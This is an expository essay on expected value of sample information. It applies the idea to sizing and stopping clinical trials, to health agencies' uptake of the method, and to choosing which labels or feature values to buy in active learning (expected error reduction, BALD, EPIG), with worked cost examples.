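The trial with 26 participants is less risky than its size suggests. The service adopts the treatment if at least 14 respond, which happens 80% of the time if the true response rate is 0.6 and 11% of the time if it is 0.4. The 11% figure would worry a regulator, who could fairly argue for a power calculation instead. That calculation needs no prior, no price for a QALY and no forecast of patient numbers, so people who disagree about all three can still accept the result, whereas someone who rejects the Beta(2,3) prior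 has little reason to accept 26 participants. Flight and colleagues propose a compromise in which the team designs the trial by value, simulates its power, and then revises the inputs if the trial has to meet a power requirement.

### Applications with a fixed design

Pilot studies are a good starting point because they supply a prior. *Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care* used a pilot trial to plan a larger one comparing two pharmacist services with usual care. At £20,000 per QALY, the best size was 780 patients per arm when pharmacists prescribed drugs and 540 when they only reviewed prescriptions. At £30,000 per QALY, the sizes fell to 690 and 460. A higher value per QALY raises the cost of a wrong decision, which by itself would favour a larger trial, so the smaller sizes suggest that the choice between the services and usual care was less uncertain at £30,000.

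Elsewhere the price of health matters much more. Kunst, Alarid-Escudero and colleagues (2019), in *A Value of Information Analysis of Research on the 21-Gene Assay*, studied Oncotype DX, a genetic test that helps to decide which women with early breast cancer should have chemotherapy. They compared three studies:

- a retrospective study of existing records, to update how the test classifies women by risk
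- a prospective observational study, to find out how many women have chemotherapy
- a randomized trial of how well the test predicts benefit.

Existing evidence supported using the test for women at intermediate and high risk, so the researchers recommended that new studies focus on women at low risk. All three studies had high value in that group, and the randomized trial had the most. It was worth $162 million at a threshold of $150,000 per QALY and $1.1 billion at $200,000. Raising the threshold by a third increased the trial's value almost sevenfold. The recommendation to run a trial holds at both thresholds, but a funder should not treat either figure as a forecast.

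In poorer countries, the range of prices is even wider. *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size*, which plans trials of alcohol interventions for HIV patients in East Africa, cites a benchmark of one to three times national income per head.

EVSI can also help researchers choose what a trial should compare. Welton (2013), in *Optimal Design of New Research When There Are Multiple Competing Health Technologies*, used it to decide how many arms a trial should have, which treatments to include and how many patients to put in each arm. A power calculation is a poor guide to what to compare because it starts from a comparison already chosen.

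Some trials randomize whole clinics or schools instead of individuals. Welton, Madan and colleagues (2014) extended the calculation to these cluster trials in *Expected Value of Sample Information for Multi-Arm Cluster Randomized Trials*. The model has to allow for differences between clusters, because ignoring them would badly overstate a trial's value. Suppose a trial enrols 50 patients in each of 20 clinics, and differences between clinics account for 5% of the variation in outcomes. The 1,000 patients then provide as much information as about 290 independent ones. Doubling the patients per clinic raises this only to 336, whereas doubling the number of clinics raises it to 580. Opening a clinic usually costs more than enrolling another patient, so the best design depends on both costs.

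### Trials that can stop early

A trial's size can be decided in stages. For example, the health service could recruit ten participants, look at the results, and then decide whether to pay £32,000 for another 16.

| Responders among the first ten | Probability | Value of 16 more participants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 31% | at most £1,400 | stop and reject |
| 3 | 14% | £12,000 | stop and reject |
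| 4 | 14% | £63,900 | continue |
| 5 or 6 | 23% | £223,700 | continue |
| 7 | 8% | £63,900 | continue |
| 8 | 5% | £12,000 | stop and adopt |
| 9 or 10 | 4% | at most £1,400 | stop and adopt |

The service continues 45% of the time and recruits 17 participants on average. The ENBS is about £289,000, which is £15,000 more than for the best fixed trial. This gain assumes that outcomes are available immediately and that the interim look costs nothing. An interim look that cost £15,000 would eliminate the gain.

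Adaptive trials already have rules for stopping early, but these normally depend on whether the treatment works, not on costs. In a *group sequential* trial, researchers test the accumulating data at planned points and stop if the result crosses a boundary. The Pocock rule makes it fairly easy to stop at an early test but requires a larger maximum sample size, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule requires very strong evidence to stop early.

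In *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design of Group Sequential Clinical Trials*, Flight, Julious and colleagues (2021) compared five designs for a trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke. They used pilot data, costs from a real grant application, and a population of 27,616 patients a year for ten years. For each of 5,000 draws of the inputs, they simulated a trial, applied the stopping rule, and kept only the data collected by the time the trial stopped. They estimated EVSI by regression. The table gives their results for the case where the clinical outcome is uncorrelated with costs and quality of life.

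| Design | Average participants | Cost | Population EVSI | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 292 | £2.13m | £7.35m | £5.22m |
| O'Brien–Fleming, two analyses | 281 | £2.07m | £7.53m | £5.46m |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five analyses | 273 | £2.04m | £7.23m | £5.20m |
| Pocock, two analyses | 286 | £2.10m | £7.13m | £5.04m |
| Pocock, five analyses | 302 | £2.18m | £6.94m | £4.76m |

Flight and colleagues conclude that the O'Brien–Fleming design with two analyses was the most efficient, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. Each population EVSI has a standard error of about £1.5 million, and that design's lead over the fixed design is only £0.24 million. Some of the error may be common to all five designs, which would make the comparison less noisy. However, the top-ranked design also appears, implausibly, to yield more information from fewer people.

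The ranking also depends on a statistical correction. A trial that stops when a treatment looks good has often stopped after a chance run of good results, so its raw estimate is too high on average. The researchers corrected for this in the four adaptive designs. Without the correction, the fixed design ranked first in their results at every level of correlation they tried. An agency needs the correction if it takes the trial's raw estimate and ignores earlier evidence, but a fully Bayesian analysis does not, because six responders out of ten give a posterior of Beta(8,7) whether or not the plan allowed for 16 more participants.

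Researchers can also decide when to stop a trial based on the value of continuing. In a design that Chick, Forster and Pertile published in 2017, researchers track the estimated net monetary benefit and stop recruiting when another pair of patients would cost more than it is expected to be worth. They calculate the stopping boundary using *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the maximum sample size, where the trial must stop, and compares the value of stopping with the average value of continuing at each point. The speech-therapy designs above stop on clinical results alone, and researchers use EVSI only to compare them beforehand.

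The prior also determines whether to use this design. If one treatment already looks much better, the service should adopt it without a trial. If its advantage looks smaller, a fixed trial is best, and if it looks smaller still, a sequential trial is best.

The longer outcomes take to arrive, the less a sequential trial can save by stopping early. In a replay of HERO, a trial of hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand, one simulated run crossed the stopping boundary after results from 40 pairs of patients. By then the trial had enrolled 114 pairs, because the economic outcomes took a year to arrive. If follow-up lasts longer than recruitment, the trial cannot stop early.

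The 2025 paper by Flight and colleagues collects three such replays, which resample data from completed British trials. ProFHER compared surgery against a sling for fractures near the shoulder, and Big CACTUS tested the speech therapy. The table gives sample sizes in pairs of patients.

| Trial | As run | Best fixed size by value | Average size, stopping on value | Gain in net benefit, stopping on value |
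|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFHER | 125 | 112 | 73 | 0.27% |
| Big CACTUS | 95 | 435 | 166 | 6.7% |
| HERO | 124 | 177 | 174 | 0.19% |

In ProFHER, the data soon favoured the sling, and the sequential trial would have needed 42% fewer patients. It would have saved about £220,000 in research costs, but the overall gain was only about £140,000, presumably because smaller samples led to slightly worse decisions. In Big CACTUS, most of the gain came from making the trial larger. The best fixed size, with no interim analysis, would have achieved 5.3 percentage points of the 6.7% gain.

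The Big CACTUS figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The reported average cost of the sequential version is £2.66 million, but 166 pairs would cost about £1.55 million at the cost per pair implied by the other two designs. All three replays also assume that interim analyses add no cost. Flight and colleagues still list prospective use as a challenge for the field.

### How often funders and agencies use it

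Health agencies have had guidance on value of information analysis for some time. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues reported on a pilot for NICE in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (2005). Fenwick and colleagues wrote a 2020 ISPOR report for the people who adopt treatments and fund research. That year, Kunst and colleagues noted that more agencies were recommending value of information analysis and predicted that agencies would soon require analysts to provide EVSI.

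Value of information methods have mostly not been adopted in practice. *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, by Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, compares Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, only the Netherlands required the analysis in submissions to its health technology agency as of October 2024. According to a June 2026 course description from the Society for Medical Decision Making (SMDM), researchers have "rarely" used these methods in practice to set priorities or design studies.

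Reviews of British practice also found little use of value of information analysis. *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments* (Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne, 2015) examined reports published between 2004 and 2013 and funded by the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), the main public funder of clinical trials. *Use of Value of Information in the Context of the Cancer Drug Fund in the UK* (2022) found that such analyses were still scarce. The fund pays for promising cancer drugs while researchers collect more data on them, which is close to the decision that EVSI was made for, but it does not require value of information analysis. These reviews cover all value of information methods, including the much easier EVPI, so use of EVSI itself can only be lower.

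Heaps and Gavan searched for analyses of advanced cell therapies, which often reach the market with evidence from small trials without a control group. They found three, none of which calculated EVSI or ENBS. This omission is easy to defend in two cases. For a leukaemia treatment with six eligible patients a year in Ireland, perfect information was worth €314,455 over ten years, too little to pay for much of a trial. For a lymphoma treatment it was worth nothing, because the treatment had no chance of being cost-effective at a price of €301,762. If the price fell until the treatment was just cost-effective, perfect information would be worth almost €4 million, so an agency negotiating such a discount would have a good reason to look at the evidence again.

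### Reasons for low use

In 2015, just after regression had made EVSI quick to compute, Welton and Thom published an editorial called *Value of Information: We've Got Speed, What More Do We Need?* The barriers reported since then have had more to do with people and institutions than with computing. SMDM's list includes unfamiliar methods, results that are hard to interpret and doubts about the assumptions, though computation is still on it. Grimm and colleagues found barriers in attitudes and knowledge, in the analysis itself, and in how agencies work. *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making* followed a Dutch committee choosing between two kinds of breast screening, and judged value of information analysis to be far from standard use.

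Evaluating the adaptive versions of the five speech-therapy designs took five to seven hours each, which is manageable. Building the economic model takes far longer, and the team has to do it before anyone has agreed to fund the trial. Flight and colleagues could start from an existing model and pilot data, and they argue that funders need to find ways to pay for this early work. Bader, Cossin and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, note that new treatments usually have no earlier cost-effectiveness study to supply a prior. A funder could pay for short pilots to fill that gap. It could also accept simpler analyses. In *Systematizing the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, a report for the American agency AHRQ, Hoomans, Seidenfeld and colleagues proposed an algorithm for deciding how much modelling a question needs, from a conceptual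 analysis to a full model.

Better software will not resolve doubts about the assumptions. In a structured overview of choices that can alter the results, Grutters warns that the usefulness of an analysis depends critically on those choices. The number of patients who stand to benefit is easy to dispute, since anyone who dislikes a recommendation can challenge the ten-year horizon. One response is to report how many patients would make the study worthwhile. In the running example, some trial is worth running if at least 228 patients stand to benefit, after allowing for delay and uptake. A committee may find it easier to agree that the number is above 228 than to agree on an exact figure.

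The separation of research funding from treatment decisions is harder to fix because it can give funders different priorities, which better software or a more accurate EVSI would not change. In England, NIHR pays for trials, NICE decides which treatments to recommend, and health service patients receive the health gains. ENBS combines the costs and health gains as if one organization held all the money. A funder with a fixed research budget might reasonably care more about value per pound spent. The ten-participant trial returns £4.40 per pound and the 26-participant trial returns £3.69, so the funder may prefer the smaller trial and spend the difference on another study.

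In workshops with British trial units and funders in 2019, participants expected some clinicians to hesitate to act on a trial that stopped earlier than a conventional one. The public might also object to a design that counts costs. The organizers thought it important to establish how much extra value the method would create over an existing design. In the replays, this ranged from 0.19% to 6.7%. Flight and colleagues suggest running a value-based design alongside an approved conventional trial, so that the team could record when the value-based design would have stopped without putting the real trial at risk.

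## Choosing the next label to buy for a classifier

A company that trains a classifier faces the research funder's problem on a small scale. It can pay a person to label one more example, and it has to decide which example to choose and whether any of them is worth the price. The calculation is the same as for a trial, with one label in place of the trial's results:

1. Take an unlabelled example from the pool as the candidate.
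2. Imagine each label it could have, and update the classifier as if that were the true one.
3. For each imagined label, work out the expected loss on the cases that the classifier has to predict.
4. Average these losses, weighting each by the current probability of that label.
5. Subtract the average from today's expected loss, then subtract the price of the label.

The company repeats these steps for every candidate and buys the label with the highest result, as long as that result is above zero. In symbols, labelling candidate x is worth, before its price,

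V(x) = Σ over j of [min over a of E(loss)] − average over y of Σ over j of [min over a of E(loss given y)]

where j runs over the cases to predict, a is the prediction for case j, and y is the candidate's label. Since a loss is a negative payoff, V(x) is the EVSI of a sample of one label. *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning* (2023) draws the same connection, naming EVSI as the most relevant value-of-information concept for scores of this kind.

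### A £2 label and a £5 error

Suppose the company has to sort a pool of messages into urgent and routine. Every misclassified message costs £5, and a person charges £2 to label a message. Once a message has a label, the company can no longer misclassify it.

One message is unlike any other in the pool, and the classifier gives it a 0.5 probability of being urgent. The expected cost of misclassifying it is £2.50. A label removes that cost but provides no information about the other messages, so its net value is £2.50 minus its £2 price, or 50p.

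Another message has a probability of 0.6 and shares its wording with ten others, which also stand at 0.6. If it turns out to be urgent, each of these neighbours rises to 0.9, and if it is routine, each falls to 0.15. (The average, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15, is still 0.6, as Bayes' rule requires.)

| | Expected cost of errors today | Average after the label | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connected message | £2.00 | £0.00 | £2.00 |
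| Its ten neighbours | £20.00 | £6.00 | £14.00 |

This label is worth £16 − £2, or £14, which is 28 times as much as the label for the isolated message. *Uncertainty sampling*, a popular rule in active learning, would still select the isolated message because its class is most in doubt.

### Expected error reduction

Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, turned the procedure into a practical algorithm, now called *expected error reduction*. They left out the price because every label cost the same. They objected that uncertainty sampling often selects outliers, whose labels help little with most cases. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, confirm that expected error reduction is the best possible rule for buying a single label. Repeating it for a larger budget only approximates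 the best choice.

Roy and McCallum used a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word appears in each class. Adding one labelled document changes only a few counts, so they could quickly try every possible label for each candidate. To save more time, they considered only 250 randomly chosen candidates per round, and each choice took less than a second.

One test of expected error reduction used posts from two online discussion groups, one about computer graphics and the other about the X Window system, and started from six labelled posts. After 16 more labels, the classifier reached 77% accuracy, compared with 89% when it had every label in the pool. The best competing method, which chose posts that several classifiers disagreed on and favoured those resembling many others, needed 68 labels to reach 77%. On a harder pair of groups, the gap was smaller, at about 42 labels against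 70. In the easier test, nearly all of the first ten posts chosen by expected error reduction were tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions, which presumably share vocabulary with many other posts.

The algorithm computes EVSI only if the classifier updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Otherwise it can assign value to a label that raises the classifier's confidence without adding information. Suppose the probabilities for the ten neighbours rose from 0.6 to 0.9 whichever label came back. Their expected error cost would appear to fall from £20 to £5, although the label provided no information about them. Roy and McCallum accept that their method favours labels that reinforce the classifier's existing predictions, and argue that the most useful labels usually agree with most of those predictions. Naive Bayes tends to give probabilities close to zero or one, so they averaged three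 classifiers trained on resampled data to make the probabilities less extreme.

### When no prediction changes

Roy and McCallum got their results using *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. They also tried counting expected errors, but they report in a footnote that performance was then "essentially random" and that they had no explanation.

A likely explanation is that a single label may not change any decision, which is also why a single trial participant had no value to the health service. Suppose a third message and ten neighbours each have a 0.9 probability of being urgent. An urgent label would move the neighbours to 0.93 and a routine one to 0.63, so the company would classify them as urgent in either case. Their expected error rate is 10% now and would still average 10% after the label (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 37%), so the label has no value for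 the neighbours.

Under log loss, the same label has a positive value because an informative change in a predicted probability lowers the expected loss, even if the predicted class stays the same. The expected loss per neighbour falls from 0.325 to 0.294.

That movement can matter later if the company buys a second such label. If the two labels are independent given a neighbour's true class and both come back routine, they would lower the neighbour's probability to 0.24 and reverse its classification. Buying the pair would save an expected 46p across the ten neighbours, although each label alone would save nothing. This is far less than the £4 that the two labels cost, so a company with only these messages to sort should buy neither. Counting errors one label at a time cannot distinguish a label that contributes to a later change from one that contributes nothing.

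Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction*, give this explanation for their results with neural networks. They compared versions of expected error reduction based on log loss and on error counting. On images of tissue that may contain cancer, the log loss version averaged 98.02% accuracy over the run, compared with 97.06% for error counting and 97.02% for random selection. A one-step rule can therefore lead to fewer errors by minimizing a loss other than the error count.

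### Putting prices on errors and labels

Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu's 2007 paper added the prices that Roy and McCallum had left out. Kapoor and colleagues start from a *risk matrix*, which lists the cost of each kind of mistake. With two classes, R₁₂ is the cost of putting a member of class 1 into class 2, and R₂₁ is the cost of the reverse. If p is the probability of class 1, an unlabelled message has an expected cost of

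(R₁₂ + R₂₁) × p × (1 − p)

The total expected cost includes messages that are already labelled, because the classifier might still get them wrong. A labelled message adds R₁₂ × (1 − p) if it belongs to class 1 or R₂₁ × p if it belongs to class 2. The learner stops when no single label is expected to lower the total by more than the label's price. Kapoor and colleagues warn that this may be too soon, because several labels together can be worth buying when none is worth buying alone.

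Their formula for unlabelled messages gives the cost of a classifier that picks a class at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. At p = 0.9 with equal costs, such a classifier errs 18% of the time, while one that always picks the likelier class errs 10% of the time. The formula overstates the cost of errors, but it avoids the problem of worthless labels. For the neighbours at 0.9, it gives the label a value of £0.81 instead of zero, and for the neighbours at 0.6 it gives £13.50, close to the correct £14.

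The formula handles unequal costs less well. It uses only the sum of R₁₂ and R₂₁ for unlabelled messages, so the difference between the two costs affects the choice only through the labelled messages.

The classifier is a *Gaussian process*, which keeps a probability distribution over possible classifiers instead of settling on one. Each classifier is a set of weights w, and the distribution over weights is approximately normal with mean m and covariance S. The probability that message x belongs to class 1 is

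Ψ(m·x / √(x·Sx + 1))

where Ψ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term x·Sx measures how uncertain the weights are in the direction of this message, and a larger value pulls the probability towards one half. If m·x is 1, for instance, the probability is 0.84 when x·Sx is zero and 0.69 when it is three.

The full update takes time proportional to the cube of the number of labelled messages, and the learner would need two updates per candidate. Kapoor and colleagues use a shortcut called assumed density filtering, which multiplies the current normal distribution by one term for the imagined label, then replaces the result with the closest normal distribution.

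The test of the method used 207 voice messages that one person received over eight months. The classifier used features such as pitch, pauses and the time of the call. A label cost one cent per second of listening, and every mistake cost $10. The table shows the results after buying 20 labels beyond the initial one per class, averaged over 20 runs.

| Question about the message | Accuracy, value of information | Accuracy, random choice | Total cost, value of information | Total cost, random choice |
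|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caller personally close? | 72.9% | 67.8% | $519 | $635 |
| Is the call from a mobile phone? | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632 | $728 |
| Is the message urgent? | 53.2% | 53.2% | $900 | $913 |

The method also did better than uncertainty sampling on the first two questions. On urgency, where the classifier was barely better than a coin toss, the method did not do significantly better than random choice.

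These results support the method's ordering of the messages, but they hardly test how it weighs the cost of errors against the cost of labels, because labels were so cheap. Unless the average message lasted more than four minutes, listening to all 207 would have cost less than the lowest total in the table, and a company with these prices and no further messages to sort would not need a classifier.

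Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. Neural networks have replaced naive Bayes and small Gaussian processes for most text and images, and Mussmann and colleagues note that the computation needed to retrain them kept expected error reduction from being widely used. Later researchers have kept the idea but changed the score and how they update the model.

### Uncertainty sampling, BALD and EPIG

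An active learner ranks candidates by a score called an *acquisition function*. Three are especially common, and each matches EVSI for a particular payoff.

| Score | What it measures | When it ranks candidates as EVSI does |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Doubt about the candidate's own class | The only payoff is getting the candidate itself right, and both kinds of error cost the same |
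| BALD | Expected information about the model's parameters | The payoff is the log score for stating the parameters |
| EPIG | Expected information about the labels of the cases to predict | The payoff is the log score for predicting those labels |

All three agreements assume that every label costs the same. Versions of uncertainty sampling measure uncertainty by the probability of the most likely class, the *margin* between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, or the *entropy*, which is the expected log loss of the current prediction. With two classes, these versions rank candidates identically.

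Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) scores a candidate by taking the entropy of its label and subtracting the entropy that would remain if the parameters were known. If every plausible classifier gives a message's two possible labels equal probability, the message scores zero because its label cannot help distinguish between the classifiers, whereas uncertainty sampling would rank it first.

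EPIG, the expected predictive information gain, needs a set of target inputs, such as the messages the company expects to receive next month:

EPIG(x) = average over targets of [entropy of the target's label − average over y of (entropy of the target's label given y)]

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) gave expected predictive information gain (EPIG) its present form in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, although *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the score to a 1992 paper by David MacKay. In *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, Hu and Mussmann (2025) show that EPIG follows from decision theory, because the label with the highest EPIG leaves the lowest expected log loss. Expected error reduction with log loss is therefore the same rule, provided the update is Bayesian. Other losses require different scores, and Huang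 and colleagues show how to derive one for any loss.

Mussmann and colleagues split the entropy of a label in a way that shows how the scores are related:

entropy of the label = noise + information irrelevant to the target + information about the target

Uncertainty sampling by entropy includes all three parts. BALD leaves out the noise, and EPIG keeps only the last part, averaged over the targets. The next table gives the scores for the three messages. In this example, labels are assumed to have no noise, so BALD equals the entropy. The targets for EPIG are the ten neighbours, and the score is the sum of the information about them instead of the average.

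| Message | Value in pounds, before the price | Entropy and BALD | Information about the ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, at 0.5 | £2.50 | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| Connected, at 0.6 | £16.00 | 0.97 bits | 4.46 bits |
| Connected, at 0.9 | £0.50 | 0.47 bits | 0.45 bits |

Like uncertainty sampling, BALD wrongly selects the isolated message here. Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model has to predict a curve between 0 and 1 from measurements taken further and further outside that interval. As the distance grows, the measurements provide unlimited information about the model's parameters, while the information they provide about its predictions falls to zero. They also found that BALD's accuracy got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more obscure examples for it to select.

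The label for the message at 0.9 is worth £2 less than the label for the isolated one, but EPIG ranks it higher because EPIG with these targets ignores the candidate's own classification. This is appropriate when the classifier will work on new messages, but not when the company only has to sort the pool.

In experiments, targeting predictions helps, but not consistently. Mussmann and colleagues ran 14 comparisons on seven sets of images. Their log-loss score clearly beat BALD in four comparisons and tied in ten, and it beat random selection in ten. In half of the comparisons, the initial labels came from a different source than the images to be classified, and the score's lead over BALD was widest there.

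Uncertainty sampling has also performed better than the £2 example suggests. Hu and Mussmann acknowledge that simple rules like this have often matched or beaten more principled ones. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) offers a reason by showing that training on the most uncertain examples moves a classifier, on average, in a direction that lowers a smoothed count of its errors.

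Knowing exactly where a classifier is wrong would not identify the best label to buy, because a label's value depends on how it changes the model's predictions on other inputs. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on images that several people had labelled, so they could calculate how much of the model's error on each image was avoidable. On medical, biological and other image sets, buying labels where avoidable error was highest gave results close to or worse than those of random selection. With one label per training image, average accuracy over the run was a median of 4% lower than with random selection. The method did help on face photographs used to predict age.

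### Avoiding a retrained model for every possible label

With 25,000 candidate images and ten classes, following the procedure literally takes 250,000 training runs to choose a single label. Small models such as naive Bayes and Gaussian processes avoided this because they can be updated with little computation, and researchers have since found three ways to avoid it for larger models.

Mussmann and colleagues train the network once and then create many versions of it by randomly switching off some of its units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They treat these versions as draws from the posterior. To simulate observing a label, they reweight each version by the probability it gave to that label.

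Suppose there are two equally likely versions of the classifier. One gives the candidate a 0.9 probability of being positive and a neighbour 0.8, and the other gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The neighbour's average probability is 0.5. If the candidate's label is positive, the versions get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the neighbour's average rises to 0.65. If the label is negative, the weights are 0.125 and 0.875, and the average falls to 0.275. This calculation requires no retraining, and is the same importance sampling that health economists use to reweight the rows of a probabilistic analysis.

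For 25,000 candidates, 100 target images, 100 versions of the classifier and ten classes, the method needs about 25 billion multiplications, which is far less work than 250,000 training runs. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of classes, so the method becomes slow with hundreds of classes. The quality of the answer also depends on whether the versions disagree where samples from the true posterior would, and dropout only roughly approximates that posterior.

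Hu and Mussmann instead use a large pretrained model to turn each image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They keep that model fixed and train only a small Bayesian linear classifier on the embeddings. The large model processes each example once, and an imagined label adds just one data point to the classifier. They focus on two-class problems because the computation EPIG requires also grows with the square of the number of classes.

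The newest approach needs no training on the labelled data. It uses a *tabular foundation model*, a neural network that has already learned from a huge number of synthetic tables. The model takes labelled and unlabelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass. *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how to combine such models with active learning, using standard rules such as the margin. Frey (2026), in *When, Where, How*, uses them to calculate EPIG. To imagine a label, Frey adds one row to the input and runs the model again.

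These models only approximate Bayesian updating, so a hypothetical label could make them more confident for no good reason, as when the predictions for neighbours rose to 0.9 whichever label came back. Frey's version avoids rewarding this by measuring the gain from the average of the hypothetical predictions instead of from the current prediction. If every label leads to the same prediction, the score is zero.

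Frey scores only 64 candidates a round to limit the number of runs. A third are the most uncertain rows, a third are close to uncertain targets, and the rest are random. The tests covered 20 data sets with up to 100 labels each. The table shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of accuracy on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, after the last label. The last column shows kappa for XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, trained on the labels the foundation model chose.

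| How the labels were chosen | Foundation model | XGBoost on the same labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.536 | 0.487 |
| Smallest margin | 0.563 | 0.514 |
| Uncertain and spread out | 0.549 | 0.504 |
| Nearest to uncertain targets | 0.570 | 0.519 |
| EPIG | 0.579 | 0.530 |

XGBoost reached only 0.498 when trained on labels chosen by its own margin, so the labels chosen by EPIG were useful to more than one model.

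The case for the full calculation is weaker than its first place in the table suggests. Labelling the rows nearest to uncertain targets did almost as well, and the difference could easily be due to chance. That rule does not simulate possible labels, and on the larger data sets it took 18 seconds per run instead of 145. Both rules also used the inputs of the test cases, which random selection and the margin rule did not. The rule that spread out its choices was clearly ahead for roughly the first 40 labels. EPIG overtook it only at about 60, presumably because a model trained on very few labels cannot reliably predict how another label would change its predictions. Frey did not test a rule that switches between the two.

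All these methods score labels one at a time, so the ten highest-scoring labels, if bought together, may all provide the same information.

### Buying missing measurements

Sometimes the labels are known and other data are missing. A shop may know which visitors made a purchase but not their income or browsing history, which it can buy from another company. Saar-Tsechansky, Melville and Provost, in *Active Feature-Value Acquisition*, apply the same reasoning to these gaps. For each missing value, they imagine every value it could take, retrain the classifier with it filled in, and average the improvement. They then divide by the price:

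score = Σ over k of P(value is v_k) × (improvement if it is v_k) / price

Ranking measurements by expected saving divided by price, instead of expected saving minus price, can change their order. A 10p measurement that saves an expected 30p returns £3 per pound, while a £2 measurement that saves an expected £4 returns £2 per pound. The second still leaves the shop £2 better off, compared with 20p for the first. The ratio suits a buyer with a fixed budget and many small purchases to choose from. It also works when the improvement is measured in accuracy rather than money, but then the buyer cannot use it to tell whether any purchase is worth making.

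The probabilities P are harder to estimate than label probabilities because a row often has several missing values. Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues predict each missing value using only the row's class, which is always known. A decision tree that used all the other measurements was generally no better, since many of them were missing too. To limit retraining, they score only a sample of the missing values, ten times as many as they intend to fill.

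They also encountered the problem of worthless purchases. One extra measurement in one row rarely changes a predicted class, so they measured improvement by log loss. Across eight data sets, this lowered the error rate by an average of 1% to 10% compared with scoring by accuracy. Log loss usually kept its advantage when they calculated both scores using the test data, so poor estimates from the training data were not the only problem with accuracy.

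The more consistent version of the method made 4% to 19% fewer errors on average than random buying, depending on the data set. In the best case, predicting purchases at an online toy shop, it reached 94% accuracy with fewer than 400 extra values, while random buying needed about 1,800.

Prices made careful selection more useful. In a test with many irrelevant measurements and random prices, buying the cheapest values first worked well when the cheap measurements were informative, but did worse than random buying when they were not. The expected-value method beat random buying under every set of prices. Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues also let the learner buy missing labels by treating the class as one more measurement. Buying both did better than buying only labels or only measurements.

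### More training data or another test

A doctor using a diagnostic model can order another test for the patient, or someone can fill gaps in the records that the model learned from. In 2009, Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Breaking Boundaries*, put these options in a single ranking. An old patient's diagnosis, an old patient's missing test result and a new test for the current patient all receive the score

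(entropy of the current patient's diagnosis − expected entropy after the purchase) / price

The comparison is possible because the model's parameters are treated as uncertain. A new training record changes the distribution of the parameters, and therefore the prediction for the current patient, while a new test changes that prediction directly. If several patients are waiting, their gains add up, and a training record can help all of them while a test mostly helps the patient who takes it.

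Kapoor and Horvitz tried this on artificial data, on 48 cases of lymph-node disease, and on the votes of 435 members of the US House of Representatives, whose party the model had to predict. They hid a quarter of the data in the first two experiments. In the artificial data, a training label cost as much as 14 test results. In all three experiments, choosing freely among the options gave the best accuracy for the money spent. In the lymph-node cases, buying only tests for the current patients did worse than buying at random, because a few training labels were so informative. By the end, buying only training labels did about as well as choosing freely.

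Each run of the lymph-node experiment had only 18 test cases, so one extra correct diagnosis raised accuracy by more than five percentage points, and averaging over ten random splits of the same 48 patients removes only part of that noise. The prices were invented, and a real test may also involve pain, risk or delay. Howard's objection to Shannon's measure also applies. A test that moves the probability of cancer from 2% to 1% reduces entropy but has no value to a patient who would get the same treatment at either probability.

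## Fitting label purchases to the decision that follows

Better predictions help a company only if they change what it does. In the earlier example, every misclassified message cost £5. Suppose instead that it costs £45 to leave an urgent message in the routine pile, but still £5 to flag a routine message as urgent. The company should then flag any message with more than a 10% chance of being urgent, because at 10% the expected costs of flagging and not flagging are equal (0.9 × £5 = 0.1 × £45).

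It can buy one of two labels, each for a message with ten neighbours. In the first group, each neighbour has a 0.6 probability of being urgent, which would rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.15, as before. In the second group, the message and its neighbours each have a 0.12 probability of being urgent. An urgent label would raise the neighbours' probability to 0.56, and a routine label would lower it to 0.06.

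| Effect on the ten neighbours | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in expected errors when picking the likelier class | 2.8 | 0.14 |
| Information about their classes | 4.46 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Saving when errors cost £45 and £5 | £0 | £17.60 |

The first label removes most of the doubt about its group, but the company would flag all ten neighbours whatever the label was. The second label barely improves accuracy, but 88% of the time it comes back routine, and the company can then safely stop flagging ten messages. A learner that ranks labels by expected accuracy or by EPIG, the expected information gained about the cases to predict, would wrongly buy the first.

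### A separate score for every loss

Huang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper traced active learning back to Raiffa and Schlaifer, start from the loss that the decision maker actually faces. Let z be the unknown outcome, a the action and ℓ(z, a) the loss. Their score for labelling a candidate is the last part of the earlier formula for a label's value, written here for a single case to predict:

average over y of [min over a of E(ℓ(z, a) given y)]

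where y is the candidate's label. The label with the lowest score has the highest EVSI. Each loss has its own score. Just as log loss leads to EPIG, squared error leads to the expected fall in the variance of the predictions.

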